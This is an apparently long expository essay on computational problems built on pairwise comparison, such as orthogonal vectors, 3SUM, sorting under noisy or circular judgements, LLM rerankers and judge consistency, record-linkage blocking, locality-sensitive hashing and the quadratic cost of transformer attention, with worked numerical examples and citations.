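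The main argument for the hypothesis used to be its derivation from SETH, an assumption about satisfiability that has since been refuted. In that derivation, each setting of half the variables becomes a vector with a 0 for every clause it satisfies and a 1 for every other clause. Zhou (2026), in *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT*, works through a formula with three clauses, "x₁ or y₁", "not x₁ or y₂" and "x₂ or not y₁". Making x₁ false and x₂ true satisfies the last two clauses, which gives the vector 100. Making y₁ true and y₂ false satisfies only the first, which gives 011. These vectors are orthogonal, so the two settings together satisfy the whole formula. If y₁ and y₂ are both false, the second vector is 110, which shares a 1 with 100 in the first position because neither setting satisfies the first clause.

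The reduction runs only one way, so the refutation of SETH left the orthogonal vectors hypothesis open. The algorithms that refuted SETH work only when every clause has at most some fixed number of variables. A similar hypothesis about formulas with clauses of any length is still open, as Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) point out in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*. It holds that no algorithm can solve these formulas in 2 to the power (1−ε)n steps, for any fixed ε above zero, even with extra time polynomial in the number of clauses. Zhou's construction works for clauses of any length, so if someone could find orthogonal pairs in n¹·⁹ steps, times a fixed power of the vectors' length, this hypothesis would be false too.

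Zhou relies on another replacement, a hypothesis proposed by Fang and colleagues about a special family of formulas whose clauses grow longer as the number of variables rises. If it is true, finding orthogonal pairs takes nearly n² steps when the length of the vectors is a fixed power of log n. Computing the edit distance between two texts of n characters, which is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one into the other, would also take nearly n² steps. Spell-checkers and programs that compare DNA sequences rely on this kind of measure.

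Another argument for the hypothesis no longer holds. According to the Hyperclique Hypothesis, finding a fully linked group of a given size in a network whose links join three or more points at once requires something close to exhaustive search. This supported the view that orthogonal pairs are hard to find among vectors of moderate length. Fischer (2026) refuted the Hyperclique Hypothesis in *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False*, using an algorithm that came almost entirely from AI models.

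Much of the remaining evidence is that people have searched for a faster method without finding one. That is not a strong reason to expect n² to be a permanent limit, because the 3SUM hypothesis had decades of such evidence behind it until October 2026.

### Proved limits for shallow circuits

Chukhin's proof of limits on finding orthogonal vectors does not depend on any hypothesis, but it applies only to constant-depth circuits. These circuits have a fixed number of layers of AND and OR gates, however long the input is, and each gate can take any number of inputs. Trying every pair needs three layers. For each pair and position, a first-layer gate checks that the two digits are not both 1. For each pair, a second-layer gate checks that every position passed. A single third-layer gate checks whether any pair passed at every position. This takes about n²d gates in total.

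Chukhin proves that no circuit of this type can do much better, even with more layers. For any fixed number of layers and any ε above zero, the circuit needs at least n to the power 2−ε gates. Vectors whose length is a fixed power of log n are long enough for this to hold. A circuit with exactly three layers needs a number of wires proportional to n² even when the vectors are only slightly longer than log₂ n. This confirms a 2019 conjecture by Kane and Williams.

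But constant-depth circuits are bad at some very easy tasks. A person can tell whether a string of N digits contains an odd number of 1s by reading through it once, while a three-layer circuit needs a number of gates that grows exponentially with the square root of N. More layers help, but for any fixed number of layers, the number of gates still grows faster than any power of N. According to Fischer, the algorithms that refuted the major hardness hypotheses in 2026 were all algebraic, meaning they relied on adding, subtracting and multiplying numbers. Constant-depth circuits cannot add up long lists efficiently, so Chukhin's bounds leave open whether an algebraic algorithm could find orthogonal vectors faster.

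### Computing inner products in batches

Computing inner products one at a time can waste work, because the same vectors appear in many pairs. Suppose the four people's vectors are the rows of one matrix and the columns of another. Multiplying the two matrices gives a four-by-four table of every pair's inner product. The entry for Ana and Dev is 0, which answers the question about the van.

A matrix multiplication algorithm can fill in this table without computing each entry separately. Strassen's 1969 method cuts each matrix into four blocks. The textbook method would then need eight block multiplications, but Strassen's needs only seven. It multiplies sums and differences of blocks, then adds and subtracts the products to get all the entries. It saves a multiplication because a single product can contribute to several parts of the table. The same method can be used for each block multiplication.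 For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, ten rounds reduce the number of multiplications from about 1.07 billion to 282 million, though they require extra additions.

For algorithms that use only arithmetic on the entries, OpenAI's method and its matching lower bound put the best possible exponent at 9/4, or 2.25. More precisely, the method takes n^(2.25+ε) steps for any ε above zero, according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). Aaronson (*HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, 2026) recalls that many colleagues were extremely confident that the exponent was 2. Aaronson was more surprised by the lower bound than by the value, having expected any proof that the exponent exceeds 2 to be nearly as difficult as proving P ≠ NP.

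An exponent of 2 would have made the average number of steps per inner product in a batch grow more slowly than any positive power of n. With an exponent of 2.25, the average grows as n⁰·²⁵. If we ignore constant factors, 1,000 vectors of 1,000 digits take about 5.6 million steps instead of a billion, or between five and six steps per inner product instead of 1,000.

Constant factors matter in practice. *What AI math is like* (Vitalik, 2026) describes most of the recent AI-discovered algorithms as "galactic", meaning their constant factors are too large for them to be useful at any practical input size.

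Batching also cannot bring the number of steps below n², because the table has n² entries and batching fills in all of them. When the vectors are much shorter than the list, known methods for multiplying long, thin matrices fill in the table in little more than n² steps, which saves nearly all of the factor d in n²d. Getting below n² requires a way to leave most of the table blank.

### Faster algorithms for 3SUM and shortest paths

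The algorithm that refuted the 3SUM hypothesis leaves most of the table blank. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. For −7, 2, 3, 5 and 11, the answer is yes, because −7, 2 and 5 do. Trying every group of three takes about n³/6 steps for n numbers. A faster method is to go through the pairs and, for each one, check a hash table for the number that would bring the total to zero. For 2 and 5, that number is −7, which is in the list. This method takes about n² steps, and for decades nobody found one with a smaller exponent.

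In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (October 2026), Alman and Vassilevska Williams presented an algorithm that takes n¹·⁹⁹⁹² steps. Anthropic's AI model Claude had discovered it, and the two researchers simplified and strengthened it.

Earlier researchers had shown how to turn 3SUM into a question about common acquaintances. There are two large groups of N people each and a small group of D people. The question is whether certain pairs, with one person from each large group, both know someone in common in the small group. If each person in the large groups has a vector of D digits that records whom they know in the small group, one inner product answers the question for each pair. There are at most N²/√D pairs to check. Computing their inner products one at a time takes about N²√D steps, while computing the whole table of inner products for all N² pairs takes a little over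 N² steps.

The new algorithm takes about N²/D⁰·⁰⁶³ steps. It starts from a matrix multiplication method that Coppersmith published in 1982 and omits the operations needed only for unwanted entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried the same idea with other matrix multiplication methods, without success. The saving is small because this bound requires N to be at least D¹⁸. Even with 10¹⁸ people in each large group, the small group can have only ten, and N² is then divided by only about 1.16.

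The orthogonal vectors problem also involves inner products, but every pair is a candidate, so the algorithm has no smaller selection to exploit. Alman and Vassilevska Williams list seven problems that have long resisted improvement, and their method speeds up all of them except orthogonal vectors and general satisfiability.

For 3SUM itself, the gain over the old method is n² divided by n¹·⁹⁹⁹², which is n⁰·⁰⁰⁰⁸. For a billion numbers this is about 1.017, so the new algorithm saves less than 2 per cent of the steps, even before counting its constant factors. It would halve the steps only if n reached 2¹²⁵⁰, a number with 377 digits.

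Other people lowered the exponent within days. Big O Speedrun, a website that tracks such records, lists a computer-checked proof of n¹·⁹⁶² from 11 October. *Bounded Knapsack in Truly Subquadratic Time* (2026) uses a bound of about n¹·⁹²⁰³. The table shows how much these changes matter, again ignoring constant factors.

| Source of the bound | Steps for n numbers | Speed-up at a billion numbers | Size at which the steps halve |
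|---|---|---|---|
| Alman and Vassilevska Williams | n¹·⁹⁹⁹² | 1.02 times | 2¹²⁵⁰ |
| Big O Speedrun | n¹·⁹⁶² | 2.2 times | about 84 million |
| *Bounded Knapsack in Truly Subquadratic Time* | n¹·⁹²⁰³ | 5.2 times | about 6,000 |

For a billion numbers, the original n² method would take about 32 years on a machine that performs 10⁹ operations a second. If the constant factors were equal, the latest exponent would reduce this by only a factor of five, to about six years, whereas a linear method would take one second.

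*3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) presents a different algorithm that fits in about five pages. It relies on the fact that adding two binary numbers involves no carrying if they never have a 1 in the same position. The sum then has a 1 wherever either number does, so 0101 plus 1010 is 1111. The algorithm scrambles the numbers at random many times, so that the right pair is likely to add without carrying at least once. It then has to find two sets that don't overlap and together make up a given third set, which simple methods can do while skipping unwanted answers. The same approach speeds up the search for five numbers that add up to zero, which researchers had believed took about n³ steps.

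The method for finding shortest paths improved even less. Alman and Vassilevska Williams reduced the number of steps from n³ to n²·⁹⁹⁹⁵, which saves about 1 per cent for a billion towns and would halve the work only at 2²⁰⁰⁰ towns. But the improvement extends to many other problems. Researchers had already proved that if shortest paths could not be solved faster, neither could tasks such as finding the second-shortest route between two places or comparing the folded structures of RNA molecules. Many of those proofs also work in the other direction, so a faster method for shortest paths also speeds up these tasks.

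## Ranking and matching without comparing every pair

A person ranking 1,000 job applicants does not have to compare all 499,500 pairs. If Ana is better than Ben and Ben is better than Cleo, the person can conclude that Ana is better than Cleo without comparing them. Mathematicians call this property transitivity. Finding matching pairs can also take fewer comparisons. Two records of the same patient usually have the same date of birth, so a clerk looking for duplicates can skip pairs whose dates differ. But people's judgements are not always transitive, and someone may have mistyped a date, so both shortcuts can give wrong answers.

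### The fewest comparisons that can sort a list

Three applicants can be ranked in six orders. Each comparison has two outcomes, so two comparisons can tell apart at most four orders, and sorting three applicants sometimes takes a third comparison. In general, k comparisons can tell apart at most 2ᵏ orders, while n items have n! orders. Sorting n items therefore takes at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case, which is about 8,530 for 1,000 items. This bound is close to n log₂ n − 1.44n, so it grows only slightly faster than n.

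A simple method for ranking 1,000 applicants comes within about 5 per cent of the theoretical minimum number of comparisons. The person keeps a sorted list and uses binary search to find each new applicant's place. Placing the last applicant takes at most 10 comparisons, and ranking all 1,000 takes at most 8,977. The person can infer the order of the other pairs, at least 490,523 of them, by transitivity.

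The bound applies only to methods that learn about the items by comparing them. Someone who trusts their own marks out of 100 can mark each applicant and put the forms in piles by mark. This takes one step per applicant but leaves applicants in the same pile tied.

Making a shortlist takes far less work than ranking everyone. A knockout tournament finds the best of 1,000 applicants in 999 comparisons. If the better applicant always wins, the second-best can have lost only to the winner. The winner had at most ten opponents, so finding the best of them takes at most nine more comparisons. Continuing in this way gives the top ten in order after at most 1,080 comparisons in total.

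### Judgements with random errors

Methods that use few comparisons are sensitive to mistakes, because they infer the order of many pairs from each comparison. If the person using binary search wrongly judges a new applicant to be worse than the one in the middle of the list, the applicant will end up in the worse half, even if every later comparison is correct.

Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, worked out how many comparisons it takes to get the order right almost every time when some answers are wrong. They assumed that each answer is wrong with a fixed probability and that repeating a question gives a fresh chance of error. When 10 per cent of answers are wrong, sorting a long list of n items takes about 2.28 n log₂ n comparisons, or roughly 22,700 for 1,000 applicants.

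The figure of 2.28 is the sum of two parts. An answer that is wrong a tenth of the time gives only 0.53 bits of information, while a reliable answer to an evenly balanced question gives one bit. Identifying the right order therefore takes about 1.88 times as many answers. The remaining 0.39 comes from repeated checks of neighbours in the final order, since only a direct comparison can show which of two neighbours is better.

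Another approach is to repeat every comparison and take the majority answer, which makes the total number of comparisons grow as n(log n)². The number of repeats has to grow with log n because a longer list gives more chances for at least one majority to be wrong.

Repeating a question helps only if the errors change between repetitions. If a judge always gives the same answer about the same pair, no method can reliably recover the full order. Gu and Xu cite an algorithm for this case that, when fewer than one answer in 16 is wrong, very probably puts all n items within a fixed multiple of log n places of their correct positions.

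### Preferences that go in circles

Some judgements have no correct order. Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) describes an employer who cares most about intelligence but does not trust small differences in test scores. If two applicants' scores differ by more than three points, the employer chooses the higher scorer, and otherwise the more experienced applicant. Suppose Ana scores 120 and has six years' experience, Ben scores 122 and has four, and Cleo scores 124 and has two. The employer prefers Ana to Ben, Ben to Cleo, and Cleo to Ana.

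Tversky produced the same pattern with five gambles, ranging from a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00. The cards gave the payoffs as numbers but showed the chances only as sectors of a disc, so small differences in probability were easy to ignore. Eight Harvard students chose between each pair of gambles 20 times over five weeks. One student took the higher payoff in 75 to 85 per cent of choices between neighbouring gambles, but took the $5.00 gamble over the $4.00 one only 15 per cent of the time. Six of the eight had circular preferences, and the pattern was statistically significant for five of them. Tversky had picked these eight from 18 because a preliminary session suggested they would behave this way, so the experiment doesn't show how common such preferences are.

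Tversky's data may not show circular preferences. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), reanalysed the data along with more than 20 other studies and argued that unambiguous evidence for them was lacking. A person whose preferences change from day to day can have a transitive order every day and still produce a circle when the days are combined. Suppose the order is Ana, Ben, Cleo on a third of days, Ben, Cleo, Ana on another third, and Cleo, Ana, Ben on the rest. Then Ana ranks above Ben, Ben above Cleo, and Cleo above Ana, each on two-thirds of days.

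A sorting method can hide inconsistent judgments. Someone who prefers Ana to Ben and Ben to Cleo will infer that Ana is better than Cleo without comparing them directly. If a direct comparison would have favored Cleo, starting with a different pair could have produced a different winner.

### Ratings and tournaments

The Bradley–Terry model turns inconsistent results into a ranking. It gives each item a strength and assumes that the odds of one item beating another equal the ratio of their strengths. If Ana's strength is 6, Ben's is 2 and Cleo's is 1, Ana beats Ben 75 per cent of the time, Ben beats Cleo 67 per cent of the time, and Ana beats Cleo 86 per cent of the time. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the observed results most likely. One upset then shifts the strengths a little, instead of sending an item to the wrong half of the list. The model also predicts results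 for pairs that have never met. It cannot represent a circle, in which Ana usually beats Ben, Ben usually beats Cleo and Cleo usually beats Ana, so it averages those results into a single strength for each player.

One can also rank items without assuming that they have fixed strengths. In *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help*, Heckel, Shah and colleagues (2016) ranked items by their average chance of beating the others, which is well defined even when preferences are circular. They found that assuming a Bradley–Terry model reduces the number of comparisons by at most a logarithmic factor, provided no result is close to certain.

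Their method is an example of active ranking, which uses earlier results to choose the next comparisons and so concentrates on items whose position is still uncertain. The benefit in practice varies. On two datasets, *Interestingness First Classifiers* (2025) found almost no difference in accuracy between active ranking and simply counting wins. Counting wins was also easier to run in parallel, because the choice of each comparison doesn't depend on earlier results.

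Swiss tournaments, common in chess, also base later comparisons on earlier results. In each round, players meet opponents with similar scores whom they haven't played before. According to *Improving Ranking Quality and Fairness in Swiss-System Chess Tournaments* (2021), with n players, log₂ n rounds are enough to ensure that a player who wins every match finishes alone at the top. For 64 players, this takes six rounds and 192 matches, compared with 2,016 matches if everyone plays everyone.

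The middle of a Swiss-system ranking is less reliable than the top and bottom. In *The efficacy-competitiveness frontier in the Swiss system*, Csató and Sziklai (2026) cite a result for eight players and three rounds. If the better player always wins, the first and last places are correct, but the middle ones may not be. Three rounds contain only 12 matches, which is too few to guarantee a full ranking because sorting eight players can take 16 comparisons. In their own simulations with 32 teams, more rounds gave a more accurate ranking.

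In *The efficacy of tournament designs*, Sziklai, Biró and Csató (2021) simulated several formats under six assumptions about who wins and found that the Swiss system ranked players most accurately. They also found that rematches were a poor use of matches. This is compatible with Gu and Xu's result that repeats are needed, because a tournament with a limited number of matches can only approximate the true order, and a new opponent usually reveals more about a player than a rematch.

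### Language models as judges

A search engine can use a fast keyword search to pick out perhaps 100 documents, then use a language model to compare and rank them. Each call to the model takes a lot of computation, so researchers try to get a good ranking from few calls.

*Efficiency-Effectiveness Reranking FLOPs for LLM-based Rerankers* (Peng, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares several methods. The table gives the results for Flan-T5-XL, a small model with 3 billion parameters, on one standard set of queries. The quality score, NDCG@10, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when documents that people judged relevant are nearer the top of the first ten results. A petaFLOP is 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations.

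| Method for 100 documents | Calls per query | PetaFLOPs per query | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search alone | 0 | – | 0.506 |
| Judging each document separately | 100 | 0.036 | 0.650 |
| Heapsort | 242 | 0.259 | 0.705 |
| Sliding window, model writes out the order | 245 | 0.282 | 0.569 |
| Bubblesort | 887 | 0.942 | 0.683 |
| All pairs, in both orders | 9,900 | 6.826 | 0.713 |

Heapsort arranges the documents in a tree where each document beats the ones below it, so finding the next best takes about log₂ n comparisons. Bubblesort compares neighbours and swaps them if they are in the wrong order, so each pass moves the best remaining document to the top. A sliding window works similarly but compares a few documents at a time. The number of calls in one pass is proportional to n, whether the window holds two documents or twenty.

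Comparing all pairs took 41 times as many calls as heapsort and raised the score by only 0.008. With the larger Flan-T5-XXL, heapsort scored slightly higher than comparing all pairs, 0.708 to 0.699. The sliding window scored low in large part because the small model had to write out the order. When Peng and colleagues worked out the order from the model's probabilities instead, the score rose to 0.689.

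A sort stopped before it finishes can produce a useless ranking. In *Active Learners as Efficient PRP Rerankers*, Figueiredo Paschmann, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) stopped each method after a fixed number of calls, where comparing a pair in both orders counted as two calls. After 300 calls, heapsort averaged a score of 0.23 because it was still building its tree, while an active ranking method averaged 0.66. After 500 calls, heapsort was slightly ahead, with 0.68 against 0.67. After only 100 calls, the active method had barely started and scored 0.30, below quicksort's 0.56.

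They used two calls per pair because the model's preference often depends on which document comes first. Reversing the order changed the preferred document in 20.6 per cent of pairs. Comparing each pair once, in a random order, uses fewer calls, and the bias tends to cancel out because it favours each document equally often. With this change, the active method reached 0.68 after 250 calls. *LLM Optimization Unlocks Real-Time Pairwise Reranking* (2025) also uses one call per pair, but always puts first the document that ranked lower in the initial search, to offset the model's tendency to favour the first position.

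The best method also depends on what a single call can do. Quicksort compares many documents with one chosen document, and a computer can run these comparisons in batches because they don't depend on each other. Wisznia, Bolaños and colleagues found in *Are Optimal Algorithms Still Optimal?* (2025) that with two comparisons per batch, quicksort needs 44 per cent fewer calls than heapsort, although heapsort makes fewer comparisons. They also cut bubblesort's calls by half or nearly half by storing answers, because its passes often compare the same neighbours again. *X-CoT* (2025) also stored answers when ranking 20 videos, which took 30 to 40 calls instead of as many as 200.

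A model that ranks ten documents in one call provides 45 pairwise results. *JointRank* (Dedov, 2025) uses this to rank long lists in a single parallel round. One of its designs arranges 100 documents in a ten-by-ten grid and has the model rank each row and each column. These 20 calls give results for 900 of the 4,950 pairs, and a rating method combines them into one ranking. In a test with GPT-4.1 mini, ranking overlapping groups of documents scored 0.709, compared with 0.577 for ranking the whole list in one prompt, and cut the waiting time from 21 seconds to 8.

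A ranking method can make fewer calls to a model but process more text. In *More Efficient LLM Reranking with Whole-Pool, Setwise, Long-Context Language Models*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) showed a model all the remaining documents in each call and asked for the best and the worst. This ranks 100 documents in 50 calls, whereas heapsort with three documents per call took 123 to find the top ten. But the model rereads the remaining documents in every call, so the amount of text grows with n², while the number of calls grows linearly. On average, the new method processed about 255,000 tokens per query and heapsort about 69,000. Heapsort's top ten was also better, scoring 0.667 against 0.627 averaged over nine models, though the gap was small or absent for the largest ones.

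### How consistent the models are

All the sorting methods depend on the model's judgements being transitive. If a judge tossed a coin for each pair, a quarter of all groups of three would form a circle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) found circles in 21 to 23 per cent of cases when GPT-3.5 Turbo compared answers from three AI models, not much better than tossing coins. For GPT-4 Turbo the rate was 4 to 8 per cent, and it was highest when the three models were about equally good. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports rates of 4.7 per cent for GPT-4o, 12.2 per cent for Llama 4 and 15.3 per cent for Gemini 2.5 on long answers to questions.

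Much of this inconsistency comes from the order of presentation. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) discarded every verdict that changed when the two summaries swapped places, and at most 1.7 per cent of the remaining groups of three were circular. In one case, though, the filter left only 117 of 800 groups. Some circles may also come from mixing several orders that are each consistent, as they can in people. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) describes a way to recover the separate orders from the combined answers.

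Once a model has compared every pair, counting the circular groups of three requires no further calls. In each non-circular group, exactly one item beats the other two. An item with s wins is the top item in s(s−1)/2 such groups, so adding this up for all items gives the number of non-circular groups, and the rest are circular. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, used this count to assess three models as judges of who should get help first in homelessness services and emergency departments. A Llama model had the fewest circular groups, but a Qwen model's rankings changed least from one run to the next. Someone choosing a judge would need to check both measures, and neither reveals a bias that the model applies consistently.

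Circles matter most when a ranking depends on few comparisons. Xu and colleagues ranked 20 AI models by how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred their answers to those of one fixed opponent. Only 20 per cent of the models kept the same rank with every choice of opponent. When the researchers compared all pairs and fitted a Bradley–Terry model, the rank correlation with human preferences rose from 0.950 to 0.964. For m models, a method inspired by Swiss tournaments and binary search did almost as well with about m log m comparisons per question instead of m².

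### Blocking

Matching problems need a different shortcut, because "is the same person as" usually holds for very few pairs and provides no ordering of the rest. Record linkage finds records that refer to the same person or thing, as when two hospitals merge their patient lists. A million records form about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs. Blocking groups records by something that matching records should share, such as date of birth, and compares only those in the same group. With 10,000 blocks of 100 records, each block contains 4,950 pairs, so the total is about 5 × 10⁷, a ten-thousandth of the original number.

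Real blocks are rarely equal in size. A single block of 10,000 people called Smith would contain about as many pairs as all 10,000 blocks of 100. If new records create new blocks of the same size, the number of comparisons grows linearly. But the number of surnames is limited, so blocks based on surname keep growing, and the number of comparisons grows quadratically again, with a smaller multiplier.

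Blocking misses some true matches. If one hospital has Catherine and the other has Katherine, blocking by the first letter of the first name puts the two records in different blocks, so they are never compared. The usual remedy is to repeat the process with a different key. If blocking by name misses 10 per cent of true matches and blocking by date of birth independently misses another 10 per cent, using both misses only 1 per cent, for about twice the work. In practice the errors may not be independent, since a badly completed form can have several mistakes.

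Recall is the share of true matches that a method finds. It is hard to measure because the missed matches are among the pairs that nobody compared. If a million records contain 100,000 matching pairs, a random pair has only a 1 in 5 million chance of matching, so checking random pairs would find almost no matches. A better approach is to compare each record in a random sample with the whole collection. For a sample of 1,000 records, this takes about 10⁹ comparisons, which a computer can do even when the 5 × 10¹¹ needed to compare every pair would be too many.

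### Locality-sensitive hashing

Some items can match without agreeing exactly on any single field. Two photographs of the same street, for example, may differ slightly in every pixel. Ordinary hashing scatters similar items across buckets, but locality-sensitive hashing puts them in the same bucket more often than dissimilar ones.

Suppose each photograph is represented by a long row of 0s and 1s. Similar photographs agree on at least 90 per cent of the digits, while unrelated ones agree on about half. A table can group photographs that have the same digits at twenty randomly chosen positions, so that only those in the same group are compared. Two unrelated photographs land in the same group with probability 0.5²⁰, about one in a million, while two similar ones do so with probability 0.9²⁰, about 12 per cent. One table would miss 88 per cent of the similar pairs, but 24 tables, each with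 its own random positions, would find about 95 per cent of them. With a million photographs, the 24 tables would bring together only about 11 million unrelated pairs, while comparing every photograph with every other would mean checking 5 × 10¹¹ pairs.

In general, let p₁ be the probability that one random digit agrees for a similar pair and p₂ the probability for a dissimilar pair. Labels have to be long enough that an item shares its label with only about one dissimilar item by chance, which means that p₂ᵏ = 1/n for a label of k digits. A similar pair then shares the label with probability p₁ᵏ, which works out as n to the power −ρ, where

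ρ = ln(1/p₁) / ln(1/p₂).

Having a good chance of finding a given similar pair therefore takes about n^ρ tables, and the work for all n items grows roughly as n^(1+ρ). In the example, ρ is 0.15, so the exponent is 1.15 instead of the 2 for comparing every pair.

The saving depends on a clear gap between similar and dissimilar pairs. If similar photographs agreed on only 60 per cent of the digits, ρ would be 0.74, and finding 95 per cent of the similar pairs would take about 82,000 tables. A million photographs would need 82 billion table entries, about a sixth of the number of pairs. Because it needs this gap, the method doesn't refute the orthogonal vectors hypothesis. Refuting it would require an algorithm that finds a suitable pair even when other pairs only just fail to qualify.

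A common alternative is a nearest-neighbour graph, which links each item to a few similar ones. A search starts somewhere in the graph, compares the query with the current item's neighbours, moves to the most similar and stops when no neighbour is closer. This works because two items that are both close to a third can't be very far from each other. Many versions add links between distant items so that a search can cross the collection quickly. In practice, a search often examines only a small fraction of the items, but it can get stuck at an item that is closer to the query than all its neighbours without being the closest overall. Engineers measure recall, the share of true nearest neighbours that the graph search finds, by scanning the whole collection for a sample of queries. Checking more items per search raises recall but takes longer.

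### Looking for new ideas

New ideas often combine old ones, so looking for them is partly a search over pairs. The economist Martin Weitzman built a theory of economic growth on this in *Recombinant Growth* (1998). Suppose there are 100 ideas, and in each round 1 per cent of the untried pairs produce a new one. The first 4,950 pairs give about 50 new ideas, which can then combine with the old ones and with each other. There are about 2,000 ideas after five rounds and about 20,000 after six. The number of possible combinations eventually outgrows any economy's capacity to test them, even if that capacity grows exponentially. Weitzman concluded that growth may be limited by the work of turning possible ideas into usable ones rather than by a shortage of possible ideas.

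The information scientist Don Swanson found a way to avoid comparing most pairs. In 1986 he noticed that some medical papers linked Raynaud's syndrome, which restricts blood flow to the fingers, to thick blood and sticky platelets. Other papers reported that fish oil reduced both. Hardly anyone had connected the two literatures, and Swanson suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's. A small clinical trial later found some benefit.

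Swanson's method is a form of blocking in which the shared middle term is the key. A researcher lists the terms linked to a disease, then looks up what else is linked to each of them, without comparing the disease with every known substance. This saves little work if the middle terms are too common, because a word such as "blood" connects so many papers that it rules out almost nothing. The method also misses links that two fields describe in different words. Recall is hard to measure because nobody has a list of undiscovered connections, but researchers can run the method on papers published before a certain date and check how many later discoveries it would have suggested.

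The pseudonymous writer Gwern proposed a less selective search in *LLM Daydreaming* (2025). A language model would continually sample pairs of concepts from memory and look for links that aren't obvious. A second model would pick out the valuable links and add them to the memory for use in new pairs. Gwern acknowledges that most attempts would fail and calls the extra computation a "daydreaming tax". He also suggests that people do something similar without noticing, because distant concepts are so rarely related that the brain probably tries many pairs in parallel to find the few that are.

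Language models have now produced breakthroughs, including new algorithms for 3SUM and matrix multiplication, though Gwern started from the premise that they had not yet done so. Those algorithms solved problems that people had already posed. A reasoner with a fixed problem can try each known method in turn, which takes one step per method, whereas looking for a useful connection between any two concepts takes one step per pair.

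If a few good ideas are enough, sampling pairs avoids the quadratic number of comparisons. If one pair in a million is useful, finding one takes about a million attempts on average, whether there are ten thousand concepts or ten million. Getting an accurate critic is harder. A critic that wrongly approves one useless pair in a thousand would pass about 1,000 bad ideas for every good one, and someone would still have to check them.

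## Pairwise comparison in transformers

Sorting and blocking save work by skipping most comparisons. The transformer, the standard design for language models, instead scores every pair of tokens in the text it processes. This operation, called attention, can connect a pronoun to a name thousands of words earlier, but the computation it requires grows quadratically with the length of the text. Researchers have proposed many substitutes that need less computation and begun to prove and measure what those substitutes lose.

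### How attention works

A transformer represents each token as a vector, here a list of ordinary numbers rather than 0s and 1s. It multiplies this vector by each of three matrices learned during training to get three shorter vectors called the query, the key and the value. To score a pair of tokens, the model takes the inner product of the first token's query and the second token's key, which means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding up the results. Training tends to make the score high when the second token helps interpret the first.

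Suppose the query for "her" in the sentence "Ana lent Ben her van" is (2, 1). The keys and values in the table are invented, and real ones are much longer.

| Token | Key | Score | e to the power of the score | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | (1, 0) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.61 | 10 |
| lent | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Ben | (0, 1) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.22 | 4 |
| her | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.08 | 0 |

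Dividing each number in the fourth column by the column's total, 12.11, gives the weights. This step is known as softmax. The output for "her" is the weighted sum of the values, 0.61 × 10 + 0.22 × 4, or about 7, most of which comes from "Ana". The model repeats the calculation for every other token.

Each pair of tokens has two possible scores, since the query for "her" and the key for "Ana" give a different score from the query for "Ana" and the key for "her". Scoring each of n tokens against every token, including itself, takes n² scores. Models that generate text usually score each token only against itself and earlier ones, which takes n(n+1)/2 scores and is why "van" is missing from the table.

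| Tokens in the text | Scores against every token | Scores against itself and earlier tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 million | 500,500 |
| 128,000 | 16.4 billion | 8.2 billion |
| 1 million | 1 trillion | 500 billion |

These totals are for one attention unit, or head. A model with 50 layers of 50 heads would compute 2,500 times as many, whatever the length of the text. *On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (Duman Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde, 2022) breaks down the work for vectors of d numbers. Computing the scores takes about n²d steps, softmax about n², and the weighted sums another n²d. The rest of a transformer mostly processes each token separately, so its work grows linearly. Going from 1,000 tokens to a million multiplies the attention work by a million and the other work by only a thousand, so attention accounts for most of the work only in long texts.

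When the model generates its answer, it keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens, so each new token needs only one score per earlier token in each head. Generating the answer can still take longer than processing the prompt, because a computer can process all the prompt's tokens in parallel but has to generate the answer one token at a time.

### Limits on faster attention

A table of travel times takes n² steps to write out, but attention doesn't have to output its table of scores. Its input and output contain only about nd numbers each, so a faster method might avoid computing most of the scores.

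One shortcut is to replace the exponential with a polynomial. Suppose 1 + x approximated e^x well enough, and each value v were a single number. For a query q, the sum of (1 + q·k)v over all keys k equals the sum of the values plus the inner product of q with the sum of all the kv. Those two sums are the same for every query, so the model could compute them once and reuse them, which takes linear time. But 1 + x is a poor approximation unless the scores q·k are close to zero. Larger scores need polynomials of higher degree, and Duman Keles and colleagues note that this method's running time grows exponentially with the degree.

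They also proved that no method can be both fast and accurate on all inputs, assuming SETH, the hypothesis about satisfiability that AI systems have since refuted. The proof shows that fast attention would solve the orthogonal vectors problem quickly. In the earlier example, two people could share a van if their rows of days had no 1 in the same position. To use attention, we need to give such pairs the highest inner product instead of the lowest. One way is to add the opposite of Ana's row, 1100, to the end of it, which gives 11000011, and to replace Dev's row, 0011, with its opposite followed by 1111, which gives 11001111. The inner product of the new rows is 4, the number of days. Each clash lowers the inner product by one, so Ana and Ben, who clash on one day, have an inner product of 3.

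The next step is to multiply every inner product by 2 ln n, so that one extra point multiplies the exponential by n², which is a million for 1,000 people. Each person's total is the sum of their exponentials. If everyone clashes with Ana, her total is at most 1,000 times the exponential for a single clash, but one compatible partner would contribute a million times that exponential. Checking the 1,000 totals therefore shows whether anyone can share, and a method that computed the totals in n¹·⁹ steps would find orthogonal pairs about as fast.

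This argument covers attention without the final division by the total. Duman Keles and colleagues extended it to softmax attention, for both exact answers and answers with a relative error below 100 per cent. They did not rule out fast methods with a small absolute error.

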